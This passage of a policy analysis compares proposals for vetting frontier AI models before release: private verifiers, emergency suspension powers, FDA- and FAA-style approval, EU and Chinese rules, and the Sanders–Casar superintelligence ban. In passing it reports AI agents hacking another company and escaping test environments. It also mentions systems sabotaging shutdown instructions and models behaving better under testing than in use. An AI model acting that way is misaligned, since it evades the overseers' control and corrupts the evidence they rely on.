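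Suppose Alder belongs to the top tier and its verifier finds that the company's defences against misuse are too weak. The verifier sends its report to Alder and the under secretary at the same time. Alder has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the problem, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is adequate. Alder must send the under secretary a full response within 30 days of the original report. This procedure does not stop Alder from launching its model on the fifteenth day. The bill would fine Alder for refusing access, missing a filing or misrepresenting the facts in its response, but not for releasing a model after an honest, unfavourable assessment. However, the under secretary's later rules would have to cover when corrective action becomes compulsory.

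A court could indirectly stop a release. Alder must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can ask a court to enforce that duty. If Alder promised in the framework never to release a model that failed a certain test, a judge could hold the company to it. But Alder would decide what to promise, subject to whatever minimum the under secretary set.

Verifiers would have some reason to report weaknesses. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, but it can keep the licence by showing that it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The House bill also shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where they cause death or serious injury through wilful misconduct. Ball would instead protect developers. Shielding verifiers could persuade cautious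 firms to enter a new and daunting line of work, but it also leaves the government's willingness to revoke licences as the main check on a careless verifier.

The duty to hire a verifier would start no sooner than a year after the under secretary licensed the first verifier with capacity to take on a client, so it would never start if no qualified firm applied.

The bill gives the secretary of commerce the main power to stop a model. A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed based on new findings. Anyone who defies an order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can lead to ten years in prison.

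These provisions respond to much of what went wrong in June. The secretary would have to give written reasons, state what would end the order and publish final orders. The developer would get a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the restriction. But the secretary could skip advance notice if the danger was too pressing, and courts could not ordinarily review a provisional order before it became final. The decision could come as late as 30 days after the developer requested the hearing. Anthropic's Fable model was off the market for only 19 days, so a similar order could end before anyone ruled on it.

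The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. With a certificate requirement alone, the Commerce Department could still use export controls for that purpose, and this provision would prevent that. Officials might still try to justify an export order on another ground, such as keeping a technology from foreign nationals.

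A model can fall short of the bill's standard without posing an imminent catastrophe. Alder could go ahead if its defences were poor enough for the verifier to object, but not so poor that the secretary could prove the danger was "present or impending". Anthropic's draft bill would leave an even wider gap. Baker Botts reports that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review developers and their models, but only a federal judge could halt one.

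The July text of the House bill would not create certified deployment nationally, and it would also prevent states from requiring it. Its preemption clause, which overrides state law, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, expressly including any requirement to obtain certification or other approval before release. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the clause's targets.

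Trahan has since begun to change this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would require more incident reporting, add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. An outline Trahan released on November 19 calls this a "federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), but the bill's new text had not appeared a week later. None of the reported changes would make a national release depend on a verifier's approval, though a state might be free to require a certificate.

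### Why supporters prefer private assessors, and what an audit leaves out

Supporters mainly argue that private verifiers can adapt quickly. Fathom, an advocacy group that promotes independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing organisations instead of fixing one testing method in statute. Fathom has a long-standing interest in the idea, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his plan. The argument is still a good one for testing methods, which go out of date quickly and which a verifier can change without waiting for Congress. It is weaker for deciding how much risk the public must accept, because that level doesn't become obsolete every few months and a legislature has more authority to set it.

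Supporters also expect private bodies to attract people whom government can't. Hassabis wants enough industry money to hire leading researchers and pay for large-scale testing. Ball thinks small teams will use AI systems to write tests and monitor companies, and he would rather let several organisations try this than rely on one agency. One might specialise in open-weight models and another in robots. The obvious risk is that assessors become too lenient with the developers who pay them, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

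If competing verifiers use different methods to examine Alder and its rival, customers may be unable to compare the results. Nguyen and colleagues would have developers pay for testing equipment that every evaluator could use, while keeping industry money away from the people who define what "safe" means. These common tools would leave room for new methods and make it easier to see when one verifier was consistently more lenient than the others.

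Critics reply that an audit of a company's own framework doesn't certify a system, because a developer can pass by following a weak plan. This criticism applies fully to the yearly audits in the FRONTIER Act. It applies less to the bill's licensed verifiers, who must judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. However, the verifiers only have to report every six months and don't have to clear each model before launch.

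Nguyen and colleagues give the best defence of examining companies in this way. They argue that a certificate describes a model at one moment and fails when the model changes between measurements, so assessors should instead certify the developer's processes and continuous monitoring. That is a good reason to keep checking after release, but it doesn't justify letting Alder launch a new model while its verifier's objections are unresolved, or give Alder's managers a reason to wait if their rival doesn't have to.

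A law could require both continuous monitoring and approval before launch. The FRONTIER Act already requires the verifier to give a signed opinion on whether a developer's remedy is adequate, and Congress could forbid each release until that opinion was favourable. The verifier, a private company, could then keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market, so the developer would need a way to appeal and the government would need to supervise the verifier much more closely. The bill currently gives only the secretary of commerce the power to stop a model.

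## A public agency that can block a release

The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model only in an emergency. Some people instead want a public authority to review every frontier model before release and block any that fail. A private laboratory hired by the developer may be able to measure how much a model helps someone attack a power grid, but it has no obvious right to decide how much of that danger the public should have to accept, because that is a political question.

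*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same with its most powerful AI models. Medicines are a better example than cars, since American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the government mostly acts afterwards, through recalls. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, also had medicines in mind when he called for an international authority in November 2026. According to Libnanews, his proposal would require companies to submit evidence comparing a model's expected benefits with its possible damage before marketing it.

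### How a veto produces evidence

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether the FDA's method would work for frontier models. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product before going further, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The definition excludes laws that require tests without giving anyone a veto, and barriers to entry unrelated to testing.

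The veto makes a company test more, because a company will usually launch on weaker evidence than a regulator will accept. The company also has to run the tests the way the regulator wants. Suppose Alder's managers would release a model once they were 95% confident that fewer than one attack in ten got past its safeguards. About 30 attempts without a single success would satisfy them. An agency that insisted on fewer than one in a hundred, with the same confidence, would need to see about 300. (If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and *n* must be large enough to bring that chance below 5%.) Alder would pay for the other 270 attempts because it couldn't sell the model without them. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval regulation comes from experiments like these, and much less from the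 official decision at the end.

The veto also affects how a company treats the regulator over several years. Drug companies earn more from their newest products than from older ones, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals. A good reputation with the FDA can make those approvals likelier and faster. AI developers probably depend even more on their next product, because rivals catch up within months. If Alder concealed a bad result in March, the same examiners would be suspicious when they reviewed the model it hoped to sell in June.

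### The conditions that AI does not yet meet

The FDA's veto works tolerably well partly because a molecule stays the same after approval, so what the agency learns from one patient applies to the next. Alder's customers, however, can retrain its AI model or connect it to software that lets it act on its own, and either change may make it more dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone has a clear rule for when an altered model becomes a new product, or for when an incident involving one version counts as evidence about another.

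Drug regulators also know roughly where to look for trouble. Many medicines strain the liver, and researchers have long-established ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it will occur. The worst harms from AI may never have happened before. Officials might be able to list some of them but not estimate their probability, and might miss others entirely. In the example above, the agency would learn something from 300 failed attacks about attackers who resemble the testers, but very little about a method that no tester had thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this problem with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn in training to behave better during tests than in use.

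An agency would also have trouble seeing what AI companies do. A drug trial involves hospitals, outside scientists and a registration with the FDA, so a company would struggle to hide one. An AI developer can test a model in its own offices and may not write everything down. Even the FDA has trouble getting information from companies. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Bank supervisors have far more information, and US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners as of May 2022.

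Finally, a regulator has to be able to enforce its decision. An abandoned drug does no harm, but somebody could steal an unreleased model and use it, which is a reason to regulate development as well as release. A laboratory could also move to a country with weaker rules. But training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the owner of the data centre would probably notice, and Carpenter and Ezell think this could help officials find undeclared projects. Lax rules don't always spread, either. European drug regulators used to demand less evidence than the FDA but moved towards American practice over time.

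Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet, though they say this doesn't prove it is impossible. They think the biggest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They expect governments to learn from lighter rules first, and the disclosure laws in California and New York are examples. But drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they concede that there might be no good way to recover from a severe enough AI disaster. Their objections apply more strongly to a regime that tries to cover every model and every harm than to one that covers the few richest developers and a short list of dangers that testers already know how to look for.

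### Amodei's proposal and the aviation model

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something of that narrower sort in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He explains that Anthropic had previously backed transparency laws because nobody could say in 2023 or 2024 what form the serious risks would take, and a stricter law written then might have imposed useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed how much damage a frontier model could do to computer security. He now wanted binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it.

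Amodei proposes that a qualified third party test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tester would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Either way, the government would decide what to do with the findings and could "block or deter" deployment of a model whose risks it judged unacceptable. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their models against theft and report safety incidents promptly. He thinks the most powerful systems might soon need stricter controls, closer to those on nuclear materials, but doesn't propose them yet.

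The essay is unclear about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. In one sentence, Amodei writes that the government should block models that don't meet high safety standards, as it would an aircraft. But in his list of proposals, the government may block a model it has found to be dangerous. If Alder's tests were ambiguous, the model would be blocked under the first rule and released under the second.

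Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the ideas as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time. Axios also expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. It is reasonable to suspect this of any company that helps write its own regulations, but the accusation fits a demanding proposal better than the less demanding one Anthropic took to Congress a few months later.

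### The narrower draft bill

On October 16 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a draft bill. When the evidence is ambiguous, the bill favours release, since the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that this would leave the government with no power over a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The government would also have no power over a model that criminals were using for fraud.

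*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, collects reactions from people who found further hurdles in the leaked text. One of them, Nathan Calvin, objected that the department would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not have to defer to this finding. According to Calvin, the draft also instructs the judge to consider the harm a restriction would do to the developer, but has no matching instruction about the harm of leaving the model in use.

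This is not approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it. Developers would have to test their models and have outsiders evaluate them, but no official would use the results to decide whether a release could begin. Alder could launch before its evaluator had finished. It would also have little reason to run the extra 270 attacks, because any remaining doubt would count in its favour. The evaluator would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. That report could start a court case, but only over a danger that somebody had already found.

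Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs, defended the draft bill in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He compared the court procedure to existing emergency powers for workplace and chemical hazards. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the government could never use the power. He added that the thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

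Thezvi replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He would let the government halt a model first and have the company challenge the order quickly in court. Halting first is better if the danger is imminent, because a hearing in which the department must rule out every alternative could take longer than the attack, but it is worse if officials invent emergencies. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but "pretty reasonable". He acknowledged that a person who takes safety seriously might still want weaker emergency powers if they didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

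The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July, has much lower thresholds. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system after unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The department could also act before anyone was hurt, such as when a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction or pursued a goal its developer never intended. Officials would have to keep the order proportionate, and might begin by disabling one capability.

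The difference matters for incidents like the one in July 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. Homeland Security could plausibly have intervened under Lieu's bill. Under Anthropic's draft, OpenAI would have had to report that its model had broken out of its test environment, but the department would have had trouble proving that a billion-dollar loss was imminent. Neither bill would have required OpenAI to get anyone's approval beforehand.

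Anthropic's draft might not protect the company from another order like the one that took its models off the market in June. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the text bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model. But Cimino says the new procedure wouldn't replace export controls, which the Commerce Department itself administers.

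### Other plans in Congress

The SAFE AI Act has the broadest sponsorship of the plans that give the main role to a public authority. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline on November 19. The announcement, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), lists compulsory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger protections, which Anthropic's draft would partly prevent. Maloy said developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. That sounds like approval regulation, but a power reserved for emergencies would leave Alder free to release a model whose homework was merely poor. The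 sponsors were still taking advice on the bill's text. (Sen. Mark Warner has a separate proposal with the same short name, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead a process for testing and verifying models, according to Crowell & Moring.)

Rep. Josh Gottheimer has called for mandatory government reviews of AI models. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which he announced with Republican Mike Lawler in September, is more modest. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes it as a request for federal guidelines on how organisations should track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Such guidelines could help a hospital control the agents it buys, but they wouldn't determine whether a developer could sell those agents.

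In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that the bill would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". The requirement could work much like an approval if developers had to supply the proof before launch, but it would be closer to an inspection if the secretary could ask only afterwards.

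An older bill includes the testing found in approval regulation but little of the power to block a release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill from Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy before putting them on the market. The stated purposes of US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) are to give Congress data and insights for later regulation. Sen. Schiff's MONITOR Act, by contrast, includes the power to block a release.

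Any of these bills would probably need Republican votes. President Trump has said that existing powers are adequate, which Reuters took to mean that he wouldn't sign new rules. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, but overriding a veto would take 290 and 67 if every member voted.

### Powers already in force in Europe and China

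The European Union can order a model withdrawn, but developers don't need its permission to release one. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with current methods, including simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because models don't need approval before release, the Commission has no list of approved models and no waiting time.

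The Act requires a check before sale, called conformity assessment, only for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The assessment covers matters such as data quality, documentation, accuracy and whether a person can oversee the system. For most of these uses, the company does the assessment itself. Outside bodies examine some biometric systems, as well as products like medical devices that already need an independent check. The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect, so there is no record of how many systems pass or how long the assessment takes.

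China comes closer to requiring approval before launch. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The assessment mostly covers what the service writes. Under a technical standard published in 2024, companies sample their training data for illegal material and put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, which must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. The listed risks include inciting subversion of the state, discrimination and infringing other people's rights. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Officials have 30 working days to register an algorithm once the paperwork is complete, but the interim measures set no deadline for the security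 assessment.

China's system shows that a government can screen hundreds of AI services before release without closing down the industry. But its task is easier than the one Amodei proposes. An official can read a thousand answers and count the forbidden ones, which resembles a drug trial much more than estimating whether a model could help design a new pathogen does. The measures also exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public.

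### Delay, political misuse and lack of expertise

Sexton, who wants mandatory vetting, admits that developers release new models every few months while the FDA can take years to act. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through testing and review, and worries that AI will soon produce more drug candidates than the system can handle. But most of those years go on trials in human patients, which aren't needed to test whether a model can break into a network. The government restricted two developers in June and cleared both in under three weeks.

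Even a short review uses up selling time, as Ball warned, and eight weeks would be nearly a third of a six-month selling period. The loss is smaller than it looks because Alder's competitors would face the same review. Sexton would also let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a new model first, which would answer OpenAI's complaint that delay keeps the best tools from security staff. He would make each decision temporary and, where possible, reversible.

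Political misuse is a harder problem, illustrated by the events of June. Sexton considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Anthropic's Fable, but doubts that a call like Amazon's about GPT-5.5 would have led to the same order. He argues that this is a reason to pass a law, because the White House already decides which models reach the market and a statute would at least make it follow a procedure. He is undecided whether CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, or licensed private assessors should make the judgement. The assessors would be further from the president's reach, but the companies they examine would pay them.

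A statute would remove some opportunities for favouritism and create others. Officials acting under Anthropic's draft would have to go to court and defend their reasons to stop a model. An agency with a veto could hurt a company just by not acting on its application. Depending on future approvals encourages developers to test honestly, but it could also encourage them to flatter the administration or keep quiet about its policies. Published criteria and appeals, which were missing in June, would limit these problems if they came with deadlines. They would work better in an agency whose head the president couldn't easily dismiss than in a department run by a cabinet member.

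The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. An agency would face the same gap in expertise. The gap may be widening. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that as models become more powerful, people find it harder to understand why the models behave as they do.

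Carpenter and Ezell's account of the FDA supports a partial reply. The FDA's power to refuse a drug let it set rules for testing, and its standards improved alongside the science. An AI agency could likewise demand tests that developers currently have no reason to invent. It could also use classified information about attackers more easily than a private firm. But the FDA drew on others' advances in pharmacology and statistics, and it could hire from established professions. CAISI's budget is $15 million, which Sexton considers too small even for systematic voluntary testing. He wants Congress to authorise at least $100 million a year, whether CAISI or private assessors make the final decision.

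## Stopping development until a regulator is ready

Congress could give CAISI more money next year, but hiring experts and inventing better tests would take much longer. Developers would keep training more capable models in the meantime. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar want developers to stop until a regulator is ready.

The case for stopping first is that nobody has a method for showing that a system far more capable than today's is safe. A regulator that certified such a system anyway would give false assurance to the hospitals and banks that relied on the certificate. The regulator could wait for better methods if models stayed as they are, but competing companies will keep making them more capable. Government must therefore halt development before it can offer meaningful certificates.

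The *Technical primer* published by Britain's AI Security Institute on November 30, 2026 supports the worry about timing. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, and the institute warns that this could make progress too fast for people to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. It says progress could also slow down.

The evidence so far points to acceleration, at least at Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's confidential research and unreleased models. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it called that figure uncertain. If the pace held, a regulator that took two years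 to develop its tests would face models that had made nearly four years of progress at the old rate.

The sponsors also doubt that companies will stop voluntarily. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders's office said developers had promised to pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. OpenAI did hold back GPT-5.6 in June, but only for two weeks and at the government's request.

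### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In March, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. On September 23, he and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which would instead stop the training of advanced models.

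The pause would cover systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more computing operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The European Union presumes systemic risk at this level, which is a tenth of the level in California's law. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

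The penalties are far heavier than those in the FRONTIER Act. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution, for companies. It compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that a company could forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. The department could also order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it.

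For Alder, the pause would eventually lead to certified deployment. The company would stop work on its next model, wait for the rules, obtain its charter and apply for approval. But the bill permanently bans superintelligence, a theoretical kind of AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. Such a system could not be certified even with evidence that it was safe, and the department would supervise its destruction.

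The lack of adequate tests justifies only the pause, since someone may eventually invent them. A permanent ban needs a further reason, such as a belief that people could never control a superintelligence or that nobody has the right to take the risk. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", a more cautious position than the bill's.

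The pause doesn't quite match the argument for it either. It would end when the department had staff and rules, even if scientists still couldn't show that a more capable system was safe. The department would then have to refuse every such system or issue the empty certificates that the pause was supposed to prevent. The outcome could depend heavily on the president, who could end the pause early by filling the department quickly and having it write weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column hostile to the bill, warns that a cabinet-level agency that decides which systems may proceed could be politicised. The bill provides for a board of experts, but it would only advise.

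### A treaty that ends when development is safe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, would make the end of a halt depend directly on safety. Its 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the limit in the Sanders bill, and track the specialised chips that such training requires. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

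The halt would have no fixed length. Development could resume once it no longer carried the risks that had prompted the agreement: human extinction caused by a system with the wrong goals, instability among states, and malicious use. A better safety test would address only some of these risks. It might show that a model had no dangerous goals, but not that one country could build it without frightening another into war. Governments would also have to agree on how much evidence was enough, so they would need something like a certification standard before lifting the halt.

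The institute would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer, because a limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. Suppose researchers halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would take 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> after four years, and so fall below the limit in the Sanders bill. That would matter in a halt lasting decades, though it may not matter much in a pause of several months. The institute concedes that the political will for its agreement doesn't yet exist.

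### Whether missing tests require a halt

One argument against a separate halt is that a strict approval law could make it unnecessary. If Alder couldn't prove its model safe, the agency would refuse approval, and Alder could keep working on the problem.

But a model can do damage before anyone applies to release it. MeriTalk reports that Sanders's office cited the attack on Hugging Face and similar cases at two other companies. Anthropic's models reached the internet from external evaluators' test environments and entered the real systems of three organisations. A Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test gave it internet access. Refusing a certificate at release would not have prevented these incidents. They are a good reason to control how companies train and test models, though better isolation might have been enough to prevent them. They don't by themselves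 show that all training above 10<sup>25</sup> operations has to stop.

The claim about false assurance is strongest for systems far beyond today's. Alder's next model might be only slightly better than the last, and an assessor could honestly certify that it had resisted 300 attacks of a known kind. Customers might think the certificate covered more than it did, but the assessor could reduce that danger by stating what it left out. The bill bases its threshold on the number of operations used in training, so it would halt a modest successor along with a system unlike anything people have tested.

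A halt might also slow work on better tests if Ball is right that developers learn mainly by watching people use their models. Researchers could still study existing models during a pause, but another part of the bill might keep them from possessing the most useful ones.

### Systems already in use

Besides superintelligence itself, the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Del Schlangen noted in the libertarian magazine Reason on November 19 that the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to get around restrictions in order to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacities to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop,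 possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, including inside the company that built it. A laboratory that wanted to study deception in a current model would therefore need an exemption.

Schlangen argues that this would outlaw the leading models of today. He has the sponsors' own words on his side. Their press release, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, states that AI models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and can automate research to build smarter AI. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace of progress because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that the company has already crossed it. (She works at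 METR but took no part in its investigation.)

A court could read the ban more narrowly. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training a model. If "automate" means doing the whole job without people, perhaps no current model qualifies. But "greatly accelerate" would still cover a model that doubled the pace of research, unless a judge decided that doubling was not enough. Tom's Guide says the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. It probably wouldn't prohibit the weaker ones, but it could prohibit the strongest.

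Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs. But he also wants to "immediately halt" the capacity of AI to develop new AI in place of people, so the bill may be partly intended to cover some current systems. The sponsors expect the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which could let a company keep the rest of its model. Removal might work for instructions on making a pathogen, but it would be much harder for AI research, because a model that writes good software for a bank can also write software for training its successor.

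Schlangen also objects that the bill bans systems for harm they could do, but any approval regime does that. His objection to the criminal penalties is more serious. The penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and managers may not know that a model has a forbidden trait until they test it. If they find the trait and keep the model, they could go to prison, which gives them a reason not to test thoroughly. Ignoring warning signs might also be reckless, but prosecutors would have to prove that the managers had seen them.

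### Definitions that a court could apply

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their September 3 summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, including systems that someone could easily modify to do so. By September 23, the definition required a system to exceed human performance across most domains. The new definition excludes a model that only equals people, but a judge would still have to decide how to count domains and whether to compare the system with an average person or an expert.

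The bill's alternative definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An assessor could test parts of that ability, such as hacking, but not all of it. The bill from Hawley and Blumenthal uses a different definition, which starts at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and mentions long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman performance, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. President Trump has made the terms more confusing by directing his administration to write "super intelligence" wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports.

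Casar said at the bill's launch that it targets recursive self-improvement. In a podcast interview released on November 11, he suggested a "skinny bill" against that alone, which would last until people had better control of the situation, and he thought some Republicans might support it. Such a bill would not have to define superintelligence, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement, a term the September bill uses only once and does not define.

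Companies don't agree on a definition of AI self-improvement. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that developers have for years used old models to write code for new ones. A ban based on the broad definition would forbid ordinary programming tools. Under the narrow definition, Anthropic could continue its current work, because people still supervise the 26% of its AI research and development that its Claude model leads. Legislators could set a limit between the two, but they would need a measure that every developer calculates the same way.

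### Whether a halt is possible or desirable

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple enough that if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast, and if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

A law would solve the problem of domestic rivals, since it would bind all of them on the same day. Foreign rivals are a harder problem. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. Both men seem to object mainly to stopping alone.

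The bill would start the American pause without waiting for a treaty. The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements, and the United States would use export controls to hinder the development of superintelligence elsewhere. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban, asking for "a more measured approach". He wants Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach a deal that each side can verify, though verification is difficult. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", so he is unlikely to negotiate a ban.

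A pause would postpone any treatments and discoveries the halted models would have produced. Sanders says he would rather be called an alarmist than "asleep at the wheel". His position is easier to defend for a short pause, whose losses people could partly recover, than for a permanent ban, which would also give up the benefits of any superintelligence that proved controllable.

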